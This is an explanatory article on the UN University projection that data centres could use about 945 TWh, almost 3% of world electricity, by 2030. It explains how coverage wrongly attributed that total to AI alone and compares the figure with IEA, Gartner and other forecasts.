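# The UN University projection that AI could use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030

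## What the UN University report said and how it was reported

On 3 June 2026 the United Nations University Institute for Water, Environment and Health published a projection that the world's data centres could use more than 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, almost 3% of the world total. Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services such as video streaming, shopping, cloud storage and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Within days several news outlets warned that AI would use 3% of the world's electricity, but the institute's figure was for all data-centre use. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's own use in 2030 at about 378 terawatt-hours, or 40% of the data-centre total. That is roughly 1.1% of the world's electricity.

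### The institute and its purpose

The institute is one of 13 that make up the United Nations University, the UN's academic arm. It specialises in water and has worked from Ontario since 1996 with support from the Canadian government. Miriam Aczel, an environmental policy researcher there, is the lead author. Kaveh Madani, the water scientist who directs the institute and won the 2026 Stockholm Water Prize, led the investigation. The other authors are Sanaz Chamanara, Mir Matin, Aria Farsi and Tshilidzi Marwala, who is rector of the university and a UN under-secretary-general. Many of the headlines said "UN warns", which is shorthand for a study by six authors and does not refer to anything UN member states agreed.

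On 23 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the big AI companies to disclose the environmental impacts of their systems and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The study's recommendations inspired that announcement, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026).

The study estimated how much carbon, water and land go with the electricity that AI uses, and how far the answer depends on where the power comes from. It multiplied an amount of electricity by a footprint intensity, meaning the carbon, water or land that goes with each kilowatt-hour generated. It did not forecast electricity demand itself but took the 945 terawatt-hours for 2030 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, so it does not independently support the IEA's figure. An Associated Press story that covered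 the study ran in the Jamaica Gleaner as *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026). In it, Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University who had no part in the work, saw value in a UN institution putting carbon, water, land and environmental justice "into one frame", on a subject where companies disclose little.

### Units and terms

A gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours, measures the total electricity used over a period such as a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, and 945 TWh a year is an average draw of about 108 GW. Companies tend to announce new data centres in gigawatts because the grid has to supply the power at every moment. That figure is usually a maximum, so converting it to terawatt-hours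 requires an assumption about how heavily the equipment will be used.

AI uses electricity at two stages. In training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text or images for weeks or months to build a model. In inference, the finished model runs to answer requests. Aczel and colleagues cite independent estimates that OpenAI used 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours (thousandths of a terawatt-hour) to train its GPT-4 model over about 100 days. The midpoint of that range works out to an average draw of 25 megawatts. Inference continues after training for as long as people use the model, and Aczel and colleagues put it at 80 to 90% of AI's total energy use.

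The report gives the example of ChatGPT, which would use about 383 gigawatt-hours a year at 2.5 billion prompts a day and 0.42 watt-hours a prompt. That is more than six times what training GPT-4 used, but less than half a per cent of the 93 terawatt-hours the report attributes to AI in 2025. Either training, longer answers, images, video and the many AI systems that are not chatbots account for the difference, or one of the two estimates is well off. Madani and Aczel both told the Associated Press that companies' secrecy made the study hard to do.

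### What the authors projected

In their passage on data centres, Aczel and colleagues write that if current trends hold, consumption "could exceed 945 TWh by 2030". That is roughly double the 448 TWh they estimate for 2025, and they equate it to "almost 3% of projected global electricity". This wording allows for demand above 945 TWh, but the executive summary is not quite consistent with it. There, they write that demand "could roughly double to 945 TWh".

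The UN University report estimates that AI used a little over 20% of data-centre electricity in 2025, or 93 TWh. If its share rises to 40% by 2030, "as some projections suggest", AI would use 378 TWh. That figure depends on both the projected data-centre total and AI's share of it. The 20% and 40% shares are rough because few operators report what their machines are working on.

Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* gives IEA figures for world electricity consumption of 28,600 TWh in 2025 and 30,700 TWh in 2027. If demand kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 34,000 TWh in 2030. On that total, 945 TWh is 2.8%, which fits "almost 3%". The table compares the projections, and its bottom row shows what remains after subtracting AI.

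| | 2025 | 2030, projected | Growth | Share of world electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 2.1 times | about 2.8% |
| AI | 93 TWh | 378 TWh | 4.1 times | about 1.1% |
| Everything else in data centres | 355 TWh | 567 TWh | 1.6 times | about 1.7% |

AI would account for 285 of the 497 additional terawatt-hours, or about 57% of the growth, but less than half of the 945 TWh total. These figures support the claim that AI is the main reason data centres will need more electricity. Attributing all 945 TWh to AI would be wrong, because the total includes electricity for film streaming, office software and online shops, much of which data centres were already using in 2025.

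### From "data centres" to "AI"

The confusion between AI's electricity use and that of all data centres began in the UN's own publications. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* names only AI in its title, although its most quotable totals cover every kind of data centre. The body text of *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release issued the same day by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, correctly assigns the 945 TWh to data centres and gives the share as "almost three per cent". But its subheading states that AI's "power use triples that of 650 million" people. That comparison is based on the 945 TWh, which is nearly three times the combined electricity use of Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. AI's own 378 TWh would be about 1.2 times their combined use.

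The release also omits the 378 TWh figure and the 20% and 40% shares, so a journalist working from it alone could not have separated AI's share from the rest. The total covers all data centres, but the release's opening phrase, "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence", can mean either all data centres or only those that power AI. Two weeks later Chua (2026), in *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report*, wrote for Physics World of "data centres that house AI infrastructure", which is closer to the narrower meaning.

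By 4 June, a published article had applied the projection for all data centres to AI alone. Amanda Turnbull-McRae, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, wrote about the study for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Her article, *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity* (Turnbull-McRae, 2026), was mainly about the argument that more efficient AI may end up using more electricity. But she also wrote that AI's energy use "could double to consume 3% of the world's electricity", which replaced "data centres" with "AI" and dropped "almost". In the projection, electricity use roughly doubles for data centres as a whole and quadruples for AI. Her sentence therefore makes AI's consumption in 2030 look two and a half times as large as projected, and its growth until then only half as fast.

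Further down, Turnbull-McRae writes that data centres consumed as much electricity in 2025 as Saudi Arabia, which is approximately right, since the report places them between France (468 TWh) and Saudi Arabia (422 TWh). She seems to have treated "AI" and "data centres" as interchangeable. *UN warns AI could double electricity use by 2030, deplete water level* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, also describes AI as doubling its consumption to about 3% of the world's power use. *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030*, a briefing for journalists from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, likewise gives 3% as AI's share. All three compare the resulting emissions with those of the United Kingdom, a comparison missing from the UNRIC release, which suggests a shared briefing text more than three separate misreadings.

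Live Science, an American science news site, republished the Conversation article on 7 June as Turnbull-McRae's *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns* (2026). The title evidently means "up to 3%", though the body of the article still gave the figure as 3%. "Up to" implies a maximum, but the authors wrote "could exceed" and set no maximum. On a world total of about 34,000 TWh, data centres would pass 3% at around 1,020 TWh, only 8% above the projection. The headline therefore overstates AI's share and wrongly implies that data centres will not exceed 3%.

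Other coverage from the same month avoided the mistake. On 8 June the Australian financial site Switzer ran the same Conversation piece as Turnbull-McRae's *UN warns datacentres may soon chew through 3% of global electricity* (2026), a headline that correctly attributes the 3% to data centres. South Africa's Mail & Guardian gave the 945 TWh total and AI's 378 TWh as separate figures. The Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner attributed "nearly 3 per cent" to data centres and reported that AI's part of the load should grow from 20% to 40%. But it gave the total as 935 TWh instead of 945, and it wrote that data centres "will" account for the share instead of the report's "could".

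### Electricity and energy

*Is it really necessary to generate another image?*, Pare's later interview with Madani for Live Science, opens by repeating that the energy used to power AI could jump to 3% of global electricity demand. Readers can correct this from Madani's answers, in which he applies the 3% to the data centres that back AI's operations. He attributes roughly 20% of the present data-centre load to AI and expects 40% "within a few years". However, he mistakenly describes the data centres' demand as "about 3% of the total energy demand of the world", when the figure refers to electricity.

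Electricity makes up roughly a fifth of final energy use, the energy that reaches homes, vehicles and factories. The rest includes fuels burned directly, such as petrol in cars, gas in boilers and coal in steelworks. A little under 3% of the world's electricity is therefore a little under 0.6% of its final energy, and AI alone would use about 0.2% of final energy.

A wider measure of energy gives a slightly lower result. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for world energy consumption in 2025 as 655 exajoules, or some 182,000 TWh, and 945 TWh is about 0.5% of that. This measure includes the fuel that goes into power stations, much of which becomes waste heat, so it is a less fair comparison for a user of finished electricity. On either measure the share is far below 3%. A literal 3% of the world's energy would be nearly 5,500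 TWh, close to a fifth of all the electricity the world used in 2025.

Madani almost certainly meant electricity. The study also uses "energy" loosely. Aczel and colleagues compare AI's 378 TWh with over nine times Nigeria's electricity consumption, and elsewhere with over nine times its "energy consumption". Only the first comparison can be right, because Nigerians also use a great deal of petrol, gas and firewood. People often use the two words interchangeably in conversation, but 3% of the world's energy is about five times as much as 3% of its electricity.

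Pare also asked how likely the numbers were to come true, given fears that AI is a bubble. Madani replied that the projection was "probably very conservative". He cited the push from private investors and from governments that see data centres as a matter of security and sovereignty, and said some of the investment was an attempt to keep up with competitors. He gave no higher figure and no estimate of how likely one was. His answer shows that he, as leader of the investigation, did not mean 3% as an upper limit. But he is a water scientist whose study took its electricity total from elsewhere, and his opinion about investment does not test the assumptions behind that total.

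## The central estimate of about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030

The 945 TWh and the "almost 3%" in the UN University report both come from the Base Case in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (April 2025), which Aczel and colleagues cite. The Base Case is a central scenario based on current regulation and the computer industry's forecasts of server shipments. The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected "around 945 TWh by 2030", or just under 3%. The agency has revisited its outlook twice since then, and its latest figure is roughly 1,000 TWh.

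### Where the 448 comes from

The 448 TWh for 2025 has a different source, almost certainly a November 2025 press release from Gartner (2025), a business and technology research company. Aczel and colleagues give no citation for the figure, but they cite the press release for AI's share. Gartner estimated 448 TWh for all data centres in 2025 and 93 TWh for AI-optimised servers, which are built around chips specialised for AI, and both numbers appear in the UN University report.

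The authors thus took their starting point from Gartner and their end point from the IEA, although each forecaster has a complete series of its own. The IEA's current figure for 2025 is 485 TWh. It comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), an update that appeared in April 2026, some weeks before the UN University report. Gartner has since revised its own forecast, but these are the figures that were available when the UN University report came out:

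| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 TWh | 980 TWh | 2.2 times | 16.9% |
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 2.0 times | 14.4% |
| UN University report, June 2026 | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 2.1 times | 16.1% |

Mixing the two barely changes the main message, because data centres roughly double their electricity use in every row. But the figures in the UN University report imply growth of 16.1% a year, which neither forecaster projected and which is noticeably faster than the IEA's 14.4%.

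Gartner's and the IEA's estimates differ by 30 TWh for 2030 and by 37 TWh for 2025, a year that was almost over when Gartner published. They differ even for 2025 because nobody measures the world total. The IEA says in a heading that "All historical data are estimates, not measurements". Very few governments require operators to publish how much electricity they use, and most companies do not report their data centres' use separately.

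Definitions may explain part of the gap. The IEA counts the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment inside data centers, and by the cooling and power equipment that supports them. It leaves out mobile phone networks, people's own laptops and phones, and cryptocurrency mining, which it estimates used around 125 TWh in 2023. Gartner did not specify in the release what it counts.

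### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The IEA builds its estimate up from equipment, starting with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre that has developed it over two decades.

For the 2025 projection, the agency took those shipments mainly from IDC, a market research company whose forecasts ran to 2028. It checked them against other industry data and extended the trend to 2030. The agency calculated the number of servers in operation by adding each year's shipments and removing the servers that reach the end of their life. In the Base Case, that number grows by more than 60% by 2030. About a third of the increase comes from operators keeping their servers for longer.

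The next input is the power of each server, which is rising quickly. The IEA calls servers with graphics processors or similar chips "accelerated servers". These chips perform many calculations in parallel and do most AI computing. A server with eight of them can have a rated power above 10 kilowatts, compared with less than 2 kilowatts for a server with two. In the Base Case, accelerated servers still make up less than 10% of installed servers in 2030 but account for almost half of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

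Servers rarely run flat out, so the IEA estimates their average draw from how busy they are:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Idle power is what a server draws when it is doing no useful work, and utilisation is the share of its computing capacity in use. The IEA puts idle power at around 35% of the rated maximum in modern machines, so a server with a maximum of 10 kilowatts draws 3.5 kilowatts when idle. At 50% utilisation, about the best average for the big cloud companies' sites, it draws 6.75 kilowatts. At 20%, which is more than most companies achieve in their own server rooms, it draws 4.8 kilowatts, so it uses about 70% as much electricity to do 40% as much work.

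In the last step, after adding storage and network equipment, the IEA accounts for overhead by multiplying the total by the power usage effectiveness ratio. The world average for 2030 in the Base Case is 1.29, which means that cooling and power equipment use another 0.29 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. The agency makes this calculation region by region and separately for three kinds of site: hyperscale centres, which companies such as Amazon and Google run on a huge scale; colocation centres, which rent out space or machines; and enterprise centres, which firms run for themselves. The projected ratio for 2030 is 1.10 for hyperscale sites and 1.71 for enterprise sites. Worldwide, the computing equipment is projected to use 732 TWh that year, and multiplying this by 1.29 gives 945 TWh, allowing for rounding.

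The same total follows from installed capacity. In the Base Case, the world's data centres have 226 GW of equipment in 2030, up from 114 GW in 2025, and draw 48% of that on average. Since one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, the result is about 950 TWh. Changing the 48% by one percentage point changes the total by about 20 TWh. If the overhead ratio stayed at its 2025 level of 1.38, the total would be about 1,010 TWh.

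Some of these inputs are weaker than others. Manufacturers know how many servers they have shipped, but the IEA takes the machines' lifetimes, power draw and utilisation largely from US estimates and applies them to the whole world. China accounts for about a quarter of data-centre electricity, and the agency finds substantial gaps in the Chinese data. The 48% average also stays the same from 2025 to 2030, even though accelerated servers, which the IEA describes as already highly utilised, make up a growing share of capacity. This may be because these servers do not reach their rated power in practice, and the agency's method does distinguish between rated and actual power. But if the true average in 2030 were 53%, data centres would use about 100 TWh more than projected with the same number of servers.

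### The four scenarios

The Base Case is one of four scenarios. In it, companies buy servers at the rate the industry forecasts, regulation stays as it is and efficiency keeps improving. In the Lift-Off Case, people and businesses take up AI faster, chip supply keeps pace, and developers avoid crowded grids by building elsewhere and generating more of their own power. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but operators meet it with less electricity by matching the size of an AI model to the task, installing more specialised chips and moving work out of enterprise sites. In the Headwinds Case, AI companies struggle to make money, investors pull back, and shortages of equipment and grid capacity delay construction.

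The table gives both editions' results in terawatt-hours. The 2025 edition's Base Case value for 2035 follows from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off would be around 45% higher by then.

| Scenario | 2030, April 2025 edition | 2030, April 2026 edition | 2035, April 2025 edition | 2035, April 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,260 | 1,008 | 1,720 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | 945 | about 1,190 | 1,193 |
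| High Efficiency | 800 | 868 | 970 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 670 | 833 | 700 | 942 |

The Base Case did not change between the two editions, but the gap between the lowest and highest scenarios for 2030 narrowed from 590 TWh to 175 TWh. The IEA lowered Lift-Off because shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections now make very fast growth less likely before 2030. It writes that Headwinds and High Efficiency "remain largely unchanged", except that they diverge from the Base Case somewhat later because investment is so strong. This seems inconsistent with its own table, in which Headwinds rose by 163 TWh in 2030 and by 242 TWh, or more than a third, in 2035.

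The Headwinds Case has also changed. In the 2025 edition, data centre consumption levelled off at around 700 TWh. In the 2026 edition, it reaches 942 TWh in 2035, about the level the Base Case reaches in 2030. Even the lowest of the IEA's current scenarios therefore reaches about 945 TWh, but five years later than the Base Case.

The High Efficiency and Headwinds totals for 2030 are only 35 TWh apart, but they are low for different reasons. In High Efficiency, enterprise sites use 107 TWh, half as much as in the Base Case, because work has moved to better-run centres. In Headwinds, enterprise sites use 255 TWh, more than in the Base Case, but hyperscale sites use less. A total of around 850 TWh in 2030 could therefore mean either that AI had thrived on efficient machines or that its growth had slowed.

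The 2030 range is probably too narrow to cover everything that could happen. It runs from 12% below the central figure to 7% above it, while Gartner's and the IEA's estimates for 2025 alone differ by 8%. The five-point change in average load worked out above would add more to the total than moving from the Base Case to Lift-Off. The IEA uses the scenarios to test particular assumptions and doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

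### Why the projection stops at 2030

The range of scenarios widens again after 2030. In the 2026 edition, the highest is 21% above the lowest in 2030 and 74% above it in 2035.

Industry forecasts of chip and server production cover the next three to five years, and lists of planned data centres cover a similar period. A company can build a data centre in two to three years, so most of those that will open in 2033 are not yet on those lists. Grids and power stations take longer to build, so the energy sector has to plan further ahead. The IEA publishes figures for 2035 mainly for that sector, and calls them exploratory.

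Shortages also keep the near-term scenarios similar. If factories can make only a limited number of AI chips a year, differences in demand have a limited effect on how many servers are installed. Those limits should ease as manufacturers and grid operators expand. Demand for AI and the electricity used per task will then matter more, and both are much harder to forecast than factory output.

In the Base Case, consumption grows by about 14% a year until 2030 and by less than 5% a year over the next five years. The 2025 edition and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* both give shares of world electricity for 2035: 4.4% in Lift-Off, 2.6% in High Efficiency and under 2% in Headwinds. The Base Case works out at a little over 3%, hardly more than in 2030. Such a sudden slowdown may happen, but the server forecasts behind the 2030 figure do not extend far enough to support it. The IEA now says consumption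 after 2030 could be higher than projected, so the share may not level off at 3%.

### The 2026 updates

In its April 2026 update, the IEA first checked its 945 TWh projection against another year of data. It estimated that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, which it again described as around 3% of world demand. The 950 is rounded from 945, which is still the figure in the agency's data tables. The regional totals for 2030 also barely changed, at about 426 TWh in the United States, 277 in China and 114 in Europe.

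The IEA left the total unchanged because it judged that the reasons for and against raising it roughly cancelled out. The biggest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025, most of it on data centres, and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026, which alone would justify a higher projection. Supply shortages, nervous investors and local opposition to new sites were reasons not to raise it.

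The IEA's current figure, from November 2026, is larger. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of policies that governments have adopted or put forward. The IEA covers the scenario in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of its main annual publication, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which came out on 19 November.

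If the figure is close to 1,000 TWh, it is 5 to 6% above the April projection and almost level with April's Lift-Off Case. Consumption would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025 to reach it. The comparison is uncertain because "roughly 1,000" could be a generous rounding and the Stated Policies Scenario is a different exercise from the Base Case. Still, a higher figure is consistent with the statement by Aczel and colleagues that consumption "could exceed" 945 TWh.

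### The share of world electricity

The share also depends on world electricity consumption, which the IEA's annual electricity report, *Electricity 2026*, projects will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Both 945 and 950 TWh are 2.8% of the 2030 total, and 1,000 TWh is just under 3.0%. Data centres used about 1.7% of the 2025 total, so their share would rise by a little over one percentage point in five years.

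World consumption is growing by about 1,100 TWh a year, more than all data centres would use in 2030. Data centres add about 92 TWh a year in the Base Case, or 8 to 9% of the increase. Factories, electric vehicles, household appliances and air conditioning account for most of the rest. Because total consumption is also growing, data centres can double their consumption in five years without doubling their share.

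The world total for 2030 is also a forecast, and it depends on factors that have little to do with computing. For example, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts growth of around 2% a year in the European Union, assuming a moderate recovery in industry. Later in 2026, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* put the world total for 2025 at 28,600 TWh, which is 400 TWh more than in *Electricity 2026*. That difference is nearly as large as data centres' total electricity use in 2024. The same update forecasts growth in world demand of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If growth continued at that pace, 945 TWh would still be 2.8% of the world total in 2030.

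The next table shows how the share changes if world demand grows one percentage point slower or faster than the 3.6% a year in *Electricity 2026*. Its rows run from the lowest to the highest IEA scenario for 2030 across both editions.

| Data centres in 2030 | World demand grows 2.6% a year (32,100 TWh) | 3.6% a year (33,600 TWh) | 4.6% a year (35,300 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 TWh (Headwinds, 2025 edition) | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
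| 833 TWh (Headwinds, 2026 edition) | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 945 TWh (Base, both editions) | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 TWh (November 2026) | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 1,260 TWh (Lift-Off, 2025 edition) | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

Almost all the uncertainty about the 3% figure comes from data-centre demand. The share of world electricity demand ranges from 2.0% to 3.8% depending on the data-centre scenario. Changing the growth rate of world demand by two percentage points, which would be a big surprise over five years, moves the central estimate's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. For 945 TWh to be a full 3% of world demand, that demand would have to grow by 2.2% a year, compared with 3% in 2025.

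The total in terawatt-hours is more useful than the share for anyone planning supply, because the share also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. If a recession reduced demand from factories and households while technology companies kept building, data centres' share would rise even if they used no more electricity than planned. The share would fall if the world electrified its cars and heating faster than expected, but supplying the 945 TWh would still take just as many power stations.

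### The evidence for the central estimate

The best argument for a figure near 950 TWh is that it starts from the machines that use the electricity. Two other common approaches have serious problems.

One way to estimate future demand is to add up announced projects. By January 2026, large electricity users in Texas, most of them data centres, had asked the grid operator for more than 230 GW of connections. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers often apply for sites they never build on, and when they do build, they install servers gradually, so a gigawatt of announced projects may add half a gigawatt of demand some years later, or none.

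The other approach is to estimate how much AI people will use and multiply by the electricity per task, but that figure varies greatly between tasks. In tests for its 2025 report, the IEA found that a small language model needed about 0.3 watt-hours to generate a text, while a six-second video of fairly low quality took about 115, nearly 400 times as much. A modest shift from text to video would make the forecast badly wrong. Counting servers avoids this problem because the same servers handle all these tasks, and each can draw only a limited amount of power.

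Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, "in line with IEA projections", according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This first-year result also supports the estimate, but less than it seems to. The 485 TWh figure for 2025 comes from the same model, and the IEA produced it before the biggest cloud companies had reported their electricity use for that year. The match confirms that manufacturers shipped about as many servers as forecast, but not how hard those servers worked, because the IEA assumed that both times.

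Electricity use by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta provides a more independent check for 2024. Together they used 110 TWh that year, 20% more than in 2023, according to company reports and, for Amazon, an IEA estimate based on its water use. In the IEA's tables, electricity use in 2024 grew by 12% at hyperscale sites and by 19% at hyperscale and colocation centres combined. The combined figure is the better comparison because the four companies also rent a great deal of colocation space. It is close to their own growth rate, which suggests that the model is about right for the fastest-growing part of the industry. There is no comparable check for enterprise sites, which used about a quarter of the total in 2025.

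Data centres would reach the projected 945 TWh in 2030 if their electricity use grew by 14.3% a year from 485 TWh in 2025, somewhat slower than the 17% growth of 2025. At 17% a year, they would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030, or 3.2% of the world total. At 12%, the average over the five years to 2024, they would use about 855 TWh, or 2.5%. The central estimate is reasonable, as it lies about midway between those two figures. The IEA's newer figure of roughly 1,000 TWh is closer to the upper one.

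Gartner's projection of 980 TWh offers some further support, since it started from a lower figure and came within 4% of the IEA's. The two projections are not fully independent, because the IEA's model draws on some older Gartner publications and both organisations rely on the industry's sales expectations. The IEA's Base Case uses industry forecasts in which annual shipments of AI chips grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. Both projections will be too low if buyers order many more chips than that and manufacturers can supply them, or too high if orders fall sharply.

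## The case that demand will be higher

Several forecasters now expect data centres to use well over 945 TWh in 2030. They argue that technology companies are ordering more chips and building more sites than the IEA's Base Case allows for, and will continue because none wants to fall behind. Madani gave Pare a similar reason for calling the projection conservative. Gartner published a higher figure a week after the UN University report.

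### Gartner's June 2026 forecast

On 10 June 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that data centres would use over 1,200 TWh in 2030. In November 2025 it had expected 980 TWh, so it raised its forecast by at least 220 TWh, or 22%, in seven months. 1,200 TWh is about 3.6% of the IEA's projected world total of 33,600 TWh, and close to the 1,260 TWh in the IEA's original Lift-Off Case.

The table sets Gartner's path beside the IEA's. The IEA values for 2026 and 2027 assume steady growth between its 2025 and 2030 figures.

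| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | Growth per year, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh | 565 TWh | 702 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | about 22% |
| IEA Base Case, April 2026 | 485 TWh | about 555 TWh | about 635 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |

Gartner's estimate for 2025 has hardly changed from the 448 TWh it gave in November, so the revision is to later years. The average growth it forecasts, 22% a year, is about six times the 3.6% that the IEA forecasts for total world electricity demand. Gartner expects growth of 26% in 2026 and 24% in 2027, and its 2030 figure implies slightly less than 20% a year after that. Most of the increase comes from AI-optimised servers and the equipment that cools them.

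Data-centre consumption grew by 15.5% in 2025 according to Gartner and by 17% according to the IEA, so the forecast depends on a sharp acceleration in 2026. Totals for that year won't help much in judging which projection is right, because Gartner starts lower and the two are only about 10 TWh apart in 2026. The growth rates are easier to tell apart, and by 2027 the totals differ by almost 70 TWh.

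Gartner also warns that "grid supply will be insufficient" for future data-centre construction, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast of 1,200 TWh. Either Gartner expects operators to generate a lot of power on their own sites, or the forecast is closer to what the industry wants than to what it will get. The first explanation seems more likely, because Gartner analyst Tony Harvey said in the November release that he expected natural gas to be data centres' main power source in the near term.

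### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Gartner's June release also gives data centres' power demand, which was 104 GW in 2025 and should reach 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. If 290 GW of equipment ran flat out all year, it would use about 2,540 TWh. Gartner expects a little over 1,200 TWh, so the average load is about 47%:

290 GW × 8.76 = 2,540 TWh

1,200 TWh ÷ 2,540 TWh = 47%

The same calculation for 2025 gives 49%. At that load, 290 GW would use about 1,250 TWh in 2030, which still fits "over 1,200".

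The IEA's average load for 2030 is 48%, so the two forecasters nearly agree on how heavily the equipment will be used. They differ mainly on how many servers companies will buy and manage to plug in. The IEA expects 226 GW of capacity in 2030, and Gartner expects 290 GW, which is 28% more and enough to explain the whole difference between 950 and 1,200 TWh. Over five years, Gartner expects the world to add 186 GW, while the IEA expects 112 GW.

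An average load of about half is less wasteful than it sounds. Dan Thompson, an analyst at 451 Research, the data-centre research arm of S&P Global, told Grama (2025) that a company building a one-megawatt cluster to answer users' requests needs the full megawatt to be available at any moment, even if few people end up using its application. Data centres have also long asked for more power than they need, according to Grama. Rapid growth widens the gap between capacity and use, because forecasters often state capacity at the end of a year, and a server that starts running in December has used very little electricity by then.

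A capacity figure in gigawatts makes demand look larger than it is. World consumption of 33,600 TWh in 2030 would be an average draw of about 3,840 GW. Data centres' 290 GW is 7.6% of that, more than twice their actual share of 3.6%, because it is the industry's maximum draw compared with the world's average. Journalists could easily make demand look larger in this way, since the investment bank Goldman Sachs has two figures for the same US data centres. The bank expected them to draw 66 GW in 2027, based on about 95 GW of capacity at 70% utilisation, the American Public Power Association reported.

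Capacity figures from different forecasters don't match either. BloombergNEF (2026), Bloomberg's energy research company, estimated that the world's data centres had 84 GW of capacity in 2025 and used 500 TWh, which implies an average load of 68% of capacity. Its capacity figure is a fifth lower than Gartner's, but its electricity figure is 12% higher. The two presumably count different things, and BloombergNEF may leave out cooling equipment or sites that are still filling up. Multiplying Gartner's 290 GW by BloombergNEF's 68% gives about 1,730 TWh, but this mixes two definitions of capacity.

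### Other high forecasts

Goldman Sachs has raised its world forecast twice in 2026. Its *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) projected that data centres' power demand would grow by 220% between 2023 and 2030, up from 175% previously. According to Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure!* (2026), that growth comes to 905 TWh, which implies a total of about 1,316 TWh in 2030, or 3.9% of the world's electricity. The bank's analysts had raised their expectations for AI server shipments, the share of high-powered servers doing inference and the pace of construction.

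*高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"*, by 赵 for the same Chinese financial news site, reports that Goldman Sachs raised its forecast a second time in September, from 117% growth between 2025 and 2030 to 170%. The 170% is smaller than the earlier 220% only because it starts from a later year. The total for 2030 depends on the figure used for 2025. Starting from the IEA's 485 TWh, growth of 170% gives about 1,310 TWh. But if the 117% was the February forecast counted from 2025, Goldman Sachs must have put 2025 at about 607 TWh, and its new total would be about 1,640 TWh, or 4.9% of the world's electricity.

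S&P Global's forecast reaches a similar total from a higher starting point. Grama reports that 451 Research's low-end case had demand rising from 860 TWh in 2025, which is 375 TWh above the IEA's figure, to 1,587 TWh in 2030. 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, but the IEA's estimate for mining would explain only about a third of the gap, so most of it must have another cause. 451 Research has demand growing by 13% a year, slightly slower than in the IEA's Base Case. Its forecast is therefore poor evidence that growth will be faster than the IEA expects, although it raises the possibility that data centres already use much more electricity than the IEA estimates.

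BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (11 November 2026) projects that data center demand will reach 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of world electricity. That is nearly twice the IEA's Base Case for the same year and 44% above its Lift-Off Case. The share is higher partly because BloombergNEF expects the world to use only about as much electricity in 2035 as the IEA expects in 2030. Using the IEA's totals for 2035, the share would be about 6%.

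If demand grew steadily from BloombergNEF's 500 TWh in 2025 to its 2,354 TWh in 2035, it would reach about 1,100 TWh in 2030. The company's May press release gives a similar figure, 1,114 TWh, but dates it "by 2050", which is probably a mistake for 2030. The release describes this amount as both 3.6% of the world total and a tenth of all electricity, but both shares cannot be right for the same year. A 3.6% share implies a world total of about 31,000 TWh, which BloombergNEF's own growth rates would produce in about 2031.

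Two more world forecasts are higher than the IEA's. The consultancy Deloitte projects 1,065 TWh in 2030, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). The market research company GlobalData expects consumption to triple by 2030, according to Power Technology's *Global data centre power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData* (2026). Three times the 2025 estimates of Gartner and the IEA would be about 1,340 to 1,460 TWh.

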